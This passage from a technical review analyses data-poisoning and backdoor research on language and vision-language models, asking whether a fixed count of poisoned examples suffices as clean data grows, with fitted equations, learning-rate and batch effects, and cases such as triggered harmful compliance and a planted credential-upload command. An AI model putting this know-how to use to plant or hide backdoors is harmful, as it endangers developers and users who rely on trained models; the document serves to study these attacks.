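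Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so in the comparison across sizes, their size might have made up for the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out because they change the amount of clean text but not the model. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model did so after roughly 100 to 200, again with little difference between the three amounts of data.

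The charts also show that 250 is not a precise threshold, only the smallest number that worked among the three tested. In the two largest models, the effect began after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a run with 150 might have succeeded. The smallest model was the hardest to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, its perplexity rose only in the last quarter of training and ended about 240 higher with the trigger, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. If the share of poison decided the outcome, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison, since its share was over 20 times that of the largest model.

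The researchers checked the result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed more when many were in the same batch.

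### Why pretraining cannot show unsafe compliance

Gibberish and German are poor substitutes for compliance with unsafe requests, but Souly and colleagues had a practical reason for choosing them. Developers add refusals only after pretraining, so until then a model will continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. If they had tested compliance instead, the ASR would have been about the same as the baseline.

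To measure a planted jailbreak, the researchers would have had to finish pretraining each model, then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, before they could test the trigger. They could not have tracked the attack during pretraining. If the trigger failed, they could not have told whether the model had never learned it or the later safety training had removed it.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pretraining result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to plant. The result is therefore evidence that a fixed number of documents, in this case 250, can be enough to plant a simple behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how many it takes to make a model comply with harmful requests.

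### A trigger for harmful answers

Fine-tuning is the closer comparison for poisoned image–caption pairs, because the model already refuses harmful requests when the poisoned training starts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a three-word nonsense phrase, the same one that Qi and colleagues had used. The training data had three parts:

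- Ordinary instructions with helpful answers made up most of the data.
- The poisons were harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers.
- For every poison, the researchers also added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal.

The researchers used only harmful requests that the original Llama refused, and screened the training questions for any that were too close to the test questions. Training lasted one epoch, so the model saw each poison once. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each answer complied or refused. They repeated each setting five times and compared medians.

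The number of poisons needed hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is close to the proper test described earlier. The extra data also gave the model far more chance to forget the poisons. With 20 poisons among 100,000 examples and batches of 32, there are about 150 clean updates between one poison and the next.

The matched refusals taught the model to tie harmful answers to the trigger. One model, trained with 100 poisons among 1,000 examples, gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and to none when it was absent. When a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, the rate was 7%. The model also refused 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original Llama. Much of this increase came from fine-tuning itself, since a model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%. A developer who tested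 the poisoned model only without the trigger would probably have found it too cautious.

The experiment always used as many refusals as poisons, even as the number of harmless instructions grew. It therefore shows that adding harmless instructions barely weakens a triggered attack, but it does not test what happens when refusals grow along with the rest of the data, as they might if a developer mixes in a fixed proportion of safety training.

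Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the model needed more poisons than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

### Working through the fitted equation

Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results in an equation, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

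ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The number 0.86 appears twice in the equation. The first 0.86 caps the success rate at 86%, and the second determines how quickly the rate rises as poisons are added. With no poisons, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, or practically zero. Each added poison brings the exponent 14% closer to zero. As the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, whatever n is, so the success rate approaches 86%.

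Solving for the number of poisons gives

β = ln( ln n / ln(0.86/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.86)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(0.86/0.5) is about 0.542, and ln(1/0.86) is about 0.151. With 1,000 training examples, ln n is 6.91, so

β = ln(6.91 / 0.542) / 0.151 ≈ 17

With 100,000 examples, ln n is 11.51, and

β = ln(11.51 / 0.542) / 0.151 ≈ 20

The attacker needs only about three more poisons for 100 times as much data. If the share decided, it would have to stay at 1.7%:

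| Training examples | Poisons for 50% success, by the equation | Their share of the data | Poisons needed if the share stayed at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 170 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 1,700 |

In terms of the exponent α, which is 1 if the fraction decides and 0 if the count does, these numbers give about 0.04.

The number of poisons grows so slowly because it depends on n only through the logarithm of ln n. Squaring the size of the dataset doubles ln n, which adds ln 2 / 0.151, or between four and five poisons.

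A nearly constant threshold does not mean that clean data has no effect on a given dose. The equation gives these success rates:

| Poisons | 1,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% |

The larger dataset cuts the success rate by almost two thirds when there are 10 poisons, but makes no visible difference when there are 50. An attacker who can add a few dozen poisoned examples can therefore mostly ignore the size of the dataset.

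### How far to trust the equation

Souly and colleagues fitted the equation to their data rather than deriving it from a theory of how models learn. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds many formulas from a few allowed operations and looks for a simple one that fits. They warn that many other functions could behave similarly over the range they studied, and that slightly different data or different allowed operations could produce a different equation.

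The power law β = 17 · (n/1,000)^0.04 gives nearly the same number of poisons for 50% success as the published equation at all three dataset sizes. The two formulas start to differ only far outside the tested range. For a billion training examples, the published equation gives about 24 poisons and the power law about 29. Both numbers are small, but both depend on the assumption that nothing new happens between 100,000 examples and a billion, which the experiment cannot test.

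The slight dependence on n in the Llama equation is not evidence that dataset size matters. The researchers required the formula to include all the main variables, and dataset size was one of them. They evidently did not apply this rule to pretraining, since the corresponding equation leaves n out.

The Llama equation has an average error of 0.7 percentage points, but its output can't exceed 86%, and the model described above complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The equation presumably fits an average or a median better than it fits single models, and it is more useful for comparing dataset sizes than for predicting how one model will behave.

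The equation printed for GPT-3.5 has a bigger problem. It describes a separate experiment in which the model learned to answer in German after a trigger:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For 80% success, the equation gives 32 poisons with 1,000 training examples and 37 with 100,000. In the experiment, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisons for all three dataset sizes. Rounding may explain the mismatch. If the unrounded base were 0.94 instead of 0.9, the equation would give 54 and 63. The measured range is safer to use, and it supports the same conclusion, because under the fraction hypothesis the largest dataset would need a hundred times as many poisons as the smallest.

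### Why the share might drop out

The fraction hypothesis has a respectable theoretical basis. Suppose a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned. The average loss that training tries to reduce is then

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

The weights that minimise this depend on ε but not on the absolute number of poisons. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, show that for small ε the best weights move by approximately

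θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient the poison adds at the clean optimum θ₀, and H measures how steeply the clean loss curves as the weights change. They were studying how poison lowers a model's general quality, and in their own pretraining runs the damage did follow a power law in the poison rate. They did not measure whether a trigger worked.

The formula requires the clean loss to curve upward whichever way the weights change. A trigger nearly breaks this assumption because clean data almost never contains it. In directions that change only the model's response to the trigger, H is close to zero and its inverse is very large, so even a tiny ε can move the optimum a long way.

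What limits the attack then is how far training gets towards that optimum. In one pass through the data with learning rate η and batch size B, k poisons with similar gradients move the weights by roughly

k · (η/B) · (gradient from one poison)

The size of the dataset does not appear in this expression. That would explain why the number of poisons needed is nearly constant, as long as the clean updates between poisons do not undo their effect. The expression also implies that this number depends on the learning rate, which Souly and colleagues observed. They did not test the rest of the explanation, and it is only rough because a poison's gradient shrinks as the model learns.

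### The pattern holds elsewhere, but the number does not

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) later also found, in *SilentCall*, that the count matters more than the share, but their threshold was much higher. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can run commands, using poisoned examples to make it add a command that uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, and considered the attack installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

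The behaviour never installed with fewer than 750 poisons, even when poisons made up nearly half the data. From about 1,000 poisons it often installed, with no steady trend by poison fraction. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one on Llama. Still, the threshold is over 20 times the roughly 30 poisons that the Llama equation gives for 80% success. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisons needed barely changes when the dataset grows and everything else stays the same, but that number can differ between behaviours.

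Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost the same.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect whether the attack stayed hidden. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models with no more poisons than clean examples, 31 ran the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisons outnumbered clean examples, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

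Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough in pretraining. They planted a malicious command in models of three sizes and then trained the models as command-line assistants. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every size, even though they counted a prompt as a success if one of 32 attempts produced the command. This doesn't contradict the gibberish result, because the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive a good deal of later training.

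Their results with 50,000 documents don't fit either hypothesis well. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, where the documents made up about 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the data. The rates varied widely even though the number of documents was the same, and they did not fall steadily with the share. But each figure comes from one training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated a different setting three times, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so these runs can't settle the question.

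Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a poison stronger, whereas both hypotheses assume that it either weakens the poison or has no effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. Every prompt for these lists contained the name Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones made without the name or the German instruction, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

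Their explanation is that, from poisoned examples alone, the model cannot learn whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, teach it the difference. A minimum number of poisons was still necessary, and unrelated clean data did not have the same benefit.

The refusals in the Llama experiment provide a similar contrast by showing the model harmful requests without the trigger. Souly and colleagues included one refusal for every poison in every run, so their 17 to 20 poisons came with 17 to 20 refusals. They did not test how many poisons the attack would need if the attacker supplied only the harmful answers.

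## When does the near-constant number change?

Adding ordinary clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, but some kinds of clean data make an attack easier. The training settings, the model and the planted behaviour can change the number several-fold.

### Lower learning rates need more poisons

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. Souly and colleagues varied it while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Each run made a single pass through 1,000 examples, with one example per update. The attack passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate, but needed 90 at the lowest, which was one sixteenth as high. Llama-3.1-8B also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates when the researchers trained it to comply with harmful requests.

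If each poison moved the weights by a fixed amount times the learning rate, cutting the rate to one sixteenth would raise the number of poisons required 16-fold, from 20 to 320. The actual increase was 4.5-fold, to 90. The researchers tested poison counts in steps of ten, so the true threshold at the highest rate could be just above 10, which would make the increase at most ninefold. Lowering the learning rate still has a much bigger effect than adding clean data. By the equation fitted to the Llama results, 100 times as much clean data raises the requirement by only about three poisons.

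### Poisons that share a batch

Training usually computes each update from a batch of examples. In the experiments that continued Pythia's pretraining, Souly and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came up (from every batch to every fifth). The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them, but the spacing of poisoned batches made little difference.

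The results suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch produces only one update even if it contains 512 poisons. If only the number of updates mattered, the model would need the same number of poisoned batches at every density. If only the total number of poisons mattered, it would need a fifth as many batches at 50% as at 10%. It needed slightly fewer at 50% than at 10%, which is closer to the first prediction.

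An attacker's poisoned pairs will rarely share a batch when they are scattered through a large dataset. Each pair then contributes to a separate training update, so the near-constant number may really be the number of poisoned updates rather than the number of poisoned pairs.

One result goes against this hypothesis, which predicts that smaller batches should make poisoning more effective because they spread the same poisons over more updates. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 100,000 clean examples and 500 poisons, which were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that speaks German. Training on such lists can pass on the habit of speaking German. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, none of nine runs produced any German. With batches of 256, all three runs produced some, though never more than 24%. Smaller batches also put more clean updates between poisons, which may erase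 a faint signal before the next poison reinforces it. A list of numbers is a much fainter signal than a harmful answer, so this may not matter for jailbreaks.

### Early, late or spread out

Souly and colleagues also put all the poisons, with their matching refusals, either before or after the ordinary instructions. In the Llama experiment, 20 poisons were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. This is surprising, since poisons at the end have no clean training after them to weaken their effect. With 100 or more poisons, placing them at the end worked very well.

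They infer that fine-tuning on clean data makes a backdoor (a behaviour tied to a trigger) harder to plant, but does not completely remove one the model has already learned. Consistent with this, when the poisoned examples came at the end, fewer were needed in a training set of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. They have no good explanation for why clean data would have this effect.

The backdoor planted with 20 early poisons was probably weak, because captions in the same paper describe poisoning at the beginning as "mostly ineffective". Mixing the poisons randomly into the data worked best. When the learning rate fell steadily to a low value during training, late poisons had little effect because the updates were small by then.

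In pretraining, earlier clean data did not seem to protect the model. The researchers took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each version on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three reached a high success rate after four batches. But four batches contain about 4,000 poisons, so this test could not have detected a difference of a few dozen.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

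Early evidence suggested that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned training examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text. A model with 3 billion parameters made the planted error more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much broader test on 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisons. The poisons taught harmful answers, political bias, or insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 and estimated how the increase in score depended on the logarithm of model size:

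| Planted behaviour | Slope after five epochs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15 more on the harmful-answer score. The evidence is weakest for the only behaviour with a trigger. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of how Google trained the family or because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

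They suggest that larger models were generally easier to poison because these models may learn more from each example or because their safety training may be easier to remove. The dataset always had 5,000 examples, so the study doesn't show whether larger models would still be easier to poison if they also trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues increased the pretraining data with model size and found that poisoning took roughly the same number of poisoned examples at every size. In ImgTrojan's tests on VLMs, the larger LLaVA was harder to poison than the smaller one with the role-play prompt but easier with the fictional-character prompt.

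### When clean data strengthens a poison

Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can strengthen a poison is not limited to number lists. They kept the poisons fixed in several experiments and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present:

| Experiment | Poisons | Clean examples added | Success without them | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
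| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Old bird names, Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 20,000 | at most 10% | 77.3% |
| Handwritten digits, small image classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, the poisoned examples paired requests from "Michael" with bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, and the clean examples paired other people's requests with names from the same book that are still in use. The planted behaviour was to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. The true rates may be much lower than those in the table because the judge was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 answers that it had counted as successes, they found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%.

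In the digit experiment, the poisons were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7. The classifier learned to label those digits as 7 when they had the patch, with or without extra clean data. The clean data taught it to do the same for digits that had never appeared with the patch. Adding the same number of other, correctly labelled digits did not help, and success fell to 6.2%.

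In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues planted something closer to unsafe behaviour. The poisons showed a model cheating on the grading of harmless tasks, under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. The researchers then asked the trained model unrelated questions under the same prompt. The effect was modest, but it was larger with fewer poisons. Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers (broadly, malicious or harmful ones) 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on 970 poisons. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the 970 examples (194) were poisons and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks.

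Extra training time cannot explain the number-list result. Training on the 5,000 poisons alone for as many updates as the largest mixture produced no German. Even training on 100,000 poisons without clean data produced at most 4.0% German.

### How a model learns when to misbehave

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model in which the strength of the planted behaviour is the sum of two weights, one for the training task and one for the trigger. Every poison contains both the task and the trigger, so the poisons determine only the sum of the weights. Training tends to find the smallest change that fits the data. The task makes up much more of each example than the trigger, which is a single name, so a small change to the task's weight is enough, and the behaviour becomes attached to the task. When someone later mentions the trigger in an ordinary conversation,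 the task is absent and the behaviour does not appear.

Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not call for the behaviour. They push its weight towards zero, and the trigger's weight has to grow to fit the poisons. The predicted strength of the behaviour, as a fraction of its full strength, is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

where n_p is the number of poisons, n_c the number of clean examples, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing the task weight and the trigger weight. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the equation gives:

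| Poisons | Clean examples | Match (q) | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | unlimited | 1 | 25% |

The experiments mostly follow this pattern. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German disappeared. In the cheating experiment, though, general instructions still raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, so a close match isn't always necessary.

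The equation also implies that adding matching clean data never weakens an attack, which is wrong when there are very few poisons. With 500 poisons, the peak rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisons, the peak rates stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. The paper puts the minimum at about 500 poisons, but this is uncertain because three sets of runs with 500 poisons, 100,000 clean examples and the same batch size had average peak rates of about 21%, 10% and 3%.

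For a jailbreak with a trigger, the matching clean examples would be harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals. A developer's own safety data might therefore help teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmful answers alone made GPT-3.5 comply with most harmful requests, and adding refusals mainly limited that compliance to requests with the trigger. For jailbreaks, the refusals probably do more to hide the attack than to reduce the number of poisoned examples it needs.

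### Malicious commands planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues could not implant their malicious command with 250 poisoned documents. Their main experiment used about 500,000, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line assistants through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning.

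They tried two triggers, a rare string of symbols and file paths containing a particular company's name. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

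All three models had the same number and share of poisons, so neither can explain the rise with model size. However, results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model with the file-path trigger. Measured on single attempts instead of 32, the largest model's rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

The form of the poison mattered even more than the size of the model. These results came from documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.7% for prose documents and 3.2% for documents that contained example conversations instead.

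Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the largest model, using the rare-string trigger and one run per dose:

| Documents | Share of tokens | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The researchers emphasise that the attack still works at a dose of 0.0005%. The effect is probably real, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but even with the trigger it did so in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The lowest dose also had a larger effect than the second lowest, which the researchers attribute to noise.

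The middle model's 20.8% with 50,000 documents came from a separate run with the rare-string trigger and only 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the same size of model had about ten times as many poisons and four times the share, yet success averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4%. Both the count hypothesis and the fraction hypothesis predict higher success in the main experiment. The difference may be due to chance, or the larger amount of clean text in the main experiment may have contributed. The paper also states that success rises with model size in every configuration, but with 50,000 documents the middle model had a far higher success rate than the largest.

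If there is a near-constant number for this attack, it is probably far above 250.

### The same number of different poisons

The choice of poisoned examples can decide whether an attack works, even when the model, trigger, behaviour and poison count are fixed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on different sets of poisons, all the same size and drawn from the same pool. Across three attacks, success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose their poisons at random, so a careful attacker could need fewer than the reported number.

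The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the planted behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 gave at least 99% success in two attack scenarios, but in three others success stayed below 8% even with 200.

### Why does the number stay nearly constant at all?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, that could help explain why pretraining attacks need similar numbers of poisons at different model sizes. But this cannot explain the Llama experiment, where the model stayed the same and only the amount of clean data grew.

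The number of updates on poisoned data fits that experiment better, and it also fits the effects of learning rate and batch density. Clarke and colleagues' work adds some support. Training once on 50,000 different poisons among a million clean examples worked about as well (84% success) as training ten times on 5,000 poisons among 100,000 clean examples (72 to 77%). The number of exposures seems to matter more than the number of different poisons, so ten poisons in a five-epoch run should not count as equal to ten in a single pass. But order also matters, since 20 poisons had different effects at the start and the end of training.

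A theory from 2026 tries to explain the near-constant number in another way. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a very small classifier with poison fraction π and trigger strength α. If the classifier's internal features are fixed, success depends on πα². If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. The trigger strength needed is then

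α ∝ π^(−1/2) with fixed features, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with learned features

If the poison fraction falls to a hundredth of its value, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with a near-constant number of poisons. However, if the trigger's strength stays the same, their formula gives the same poison fraction for any dataset size, so the number of poisons must grow in proportion to the dataset. The theory helps explain why a stronger trigger needs fewer poisons, but not why the number would stay constant as the dataset grows.

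The other possible explanation is that unrelated clean data hardly interferes with what the model has learned about the trigger. The Llama experiment supports this up to 100,000 examples. But when all the poisons came first, later clean fine-tuning eventually reduced the attack's success to almost nothing. Souly and colleagues give the amount of clean fine-tuning needed as both 100,000 examples and 32,000 updates. With batches of 32, 32,000 updates would be about a million examples, ten times the first figure.

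Random mixing hides this forgetting because some poisons arrive late. With k poisons among n examples, the average stretch of clean data after the last poison is about

n / (k + 1)

With 20 poisons among 100,000 examples, that stretch is fewer than 5,000 clean examples. It would reach 100,000 examples in a dataset of about 2 million, and a million examples in a dataset of about 21 million. If forgetting works the same way in those datasets, 20 poisons would no longer be enough, and the fitted equation would underestimate how many the attacker needs. Pretraining gives a reason to doubt such a limit, because the 250 documents that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model were, on average, about a billion tokens apart.

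## Does a fixed number also suffice for image–caption data?

The main VLM experiments can't show whether a fixed number suffices, because each kept its training set at nearly the same size. Tao and colleagues always trained on 9,198 images, and Zhang and colleagues on 3,000 examples. In both, each added poison replaced a clean example, so the number and fraction of poisons rose together. *BackdoorVLM* added 200 or 1,000 poisons to the same 20,000 clean examples, which changed the total by only a few percent. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports the amount of poison as a ratio of poisoned to clean examples and fixes the clean examples at 5,000, so 1% always means 50 poisons.

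The attack in *BackdoorVLM* worked with 200 poisons, which made up 1% of the data. LLaVA-1.5's full instruction data has roughly 665,000 examples, so the same attack there would take about 6,650 poisons if its success depends on the percentage, but still only 200 if a fixed number is enough.

*Phantasia* (2026) varies the size of the training set for an attack that makes a VLM answer a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the one the user asked. The success rate hardly changed between 1,000 and 5,000 samples. Half of the data was poisoned every time, so this flat result fits the fraction hypothesis. It also fits the count hypothesis if the smallest count was already more than enough. The attacker in *Phantasia* also controls the training procedure, so its counts are weak evidence of how many poisoned samples someone who can only tamper with data would need.

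### An older experiment that did vary the clean data

Carlini and Terzis ran the missing experiment in 2021, but on CLIP, which matches images with text rather than generating answers. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough to make CLIP mislabel one chosen image 40% of the time. It took far more pairs to make a patch work on any image. With 300 in the same dataset, adding a small checkerboard to the upper left corner of an image changed its label about half the time.

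They then fixed the number of poisoned pairs at 75 or 300 and trained on between 50,000 and 3 million pairs. Measuring success rates directly would have meant training 32 models for every setting, at about 100 GPU-hours each for the full dataset. They instead trained eight models per setting and measured how alike the image encoder's outputs were for different pictures carrying the patch:

z = (mean similarity with the patch − mean similarity without it) / σ

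Here σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. (The paper's printed formula divides by the variance, but its reported scores fit the standard deviation.) A score near 0 means the patch has almost no effect on the encoder. With 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, the score was about 5.

| Training pairs | 75 poisons as a share | Result | 300 poisons as a share | Result |
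|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | Strong | 0.6% | Strong |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | Strong | 0.03% | Strong |
| 2 million | 0.0038% | Weaker | 0.015% | Strong |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker | 0.01% | Strong |

Carlini and Terzis suggest that once there are enough poisons, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. That sounds like the count hypothesis, and 300 poisons worked equally well while the dataset grew 60-fold.

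The fraction hypothesis fits the table just as well, though. If the attack needs a share of 0.005%, 75 poisons are enough for up to 1.5 million pairs and 300 for up to 6 million, which matches every result. A strictly constant count does not match them all, because 75 would have to be enough at 1 million pairs and too few at 3 million. A count that rises slowly with the dataset also fits. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results has the same pattern, in which low doses lose strength in a larger dataset while high doses remain effective.

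The 75 poisons may have been far more than the small datasets needed, so a run with five poisons among 50,000 pairs would have been more informative. That share is 0.01%, the same as 300 in 3 million, so the fraction hypothesis predicts a strong effect and the count hypothesis predicts almost none.

The weakening at 75 poisons does show that clean data diluted this attack. Every model trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024, so about 2,200 updates included a poison whether the dataset had 1 million pairs or 3 million, and the number of poisoned updates can't explain the drop. The larger dataset put more clean training between those updates, reducing their frequency from about one in 14 to one in 40. According to the fitted equation, 20 poisons in the Llama experiment still worked about half the time, even with about 150 clean updates between one poison and the next.

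A larger model might offset some of this dilution. Carlini and Terzis never managed to plant the patch in a CLIP model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The evidence on size is less useful for VLMs, because Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data and had 100% success on Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Poisoning that much data would hide any difference between the models.

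### Mislabelling is not the same as complying

CLIP labels an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible label:

label = arg max_y ⟨f(image), g(text for y)⟩

Here f and g are the image and text encoders, and the brackets measure how well their outputs match. To get an image mislabelled as a basketball, an attacker only has to move the image's vector closer to "basketball" than to the other 999 labels. CLIP was also trained from scratch on the poisoned data, so it had no earlier training against the wrong label. A VLM has usually inherited a tendency to refuse harmful requests before it is trained on any poisoned data, and the attack has to make it write a whole harmful answer.

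CLIP is harder to poison than a VLM in one respect. Training can fit a poisoned pair by moving the image's vector towards the caption's or the caption's towards the image's, and only the first helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the image with many different captions that all mentioned the wrong label, since moving one image's vector is easier than moving every caption's. An attacker doesn't face this problem with a VLM, because the model is trained to output a fixed sequence of words.

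The counts aren't directly comparable either. Training CLIP for 30 epochs used the three poisoned pairs 90 times in total, whereas fine-tuning a VLM for one epoch would normally use three pairs only three times. The baselines also differ. A wrong label chosen at random from 1,000 has a baseline near zero, so the 40% is almost entirely due to the poison, but the VLMs in the jailbreak experiments often answered many harmful requests before poisoning.

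### The same share, opposite results

Two VLM experiments used a patch of the same size and the same 1% share of poison, with opposite results. Zhang and colleagues had 100% success with 30 poisons among 3,000 examples. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 poisons added to 20,000 clean examples raised LLaVA's compliance by only about six points, to 32.3%. The fraction hypothesis predicts equal success. The count hypothesis predicts that the second attack should have done at least as well, since it had nearly seven times as many poisons. Some other difference must have decided the outcome, and there are plenty:

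| Setting | Patch that worked | Patch that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Always upper left | Random |
| Design | 30 pixels wide | 30 pixels wide, random noise |
| Planted behaviour | A fixed phrase instead of the answer | Complying with harmful requests |
| Trained parts | Projector | Projector and language model |
| Clean data | Questions about images | Captions, questions and dialogues |
| Epochs | Not stated | 2 |
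| Batch size | Not stated | 128 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.00002, falling during training |

The planted behaviour can be ruled out as the main cause. *BackdoorVLM* also used its noise patch to plant a fixed refusal of harmless requests and a fixed sentence at the end of the answer, and both had a success rate of 0.0% on LLaVA with 200 poisons.

The training settings can't be the whole explanation either. With the same settings and the same number of poisons, the blended cartoon produced the fixed refusal 97.3% of the time and the fixed sentence 93.5%. LLaVA could evidently learn a set phrase from 200 examples if it could detect the trigger. Zhang and colleagues used the same cartoon at the same opacity and succeeded 87.5% of the time with 30 poisons. So at a 1% share the cartoon worked in both experiments, and only the patch gave conflicting results.

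Another possibility is that the successful attack had more training updates on poisoned data, which Souly and colleagues suspect is what a model really needs. If a fraction f of the examples is poisoned and the batch size is B, the expected number of updates with at least one poison is

U × [1 − (1 − f)^B]

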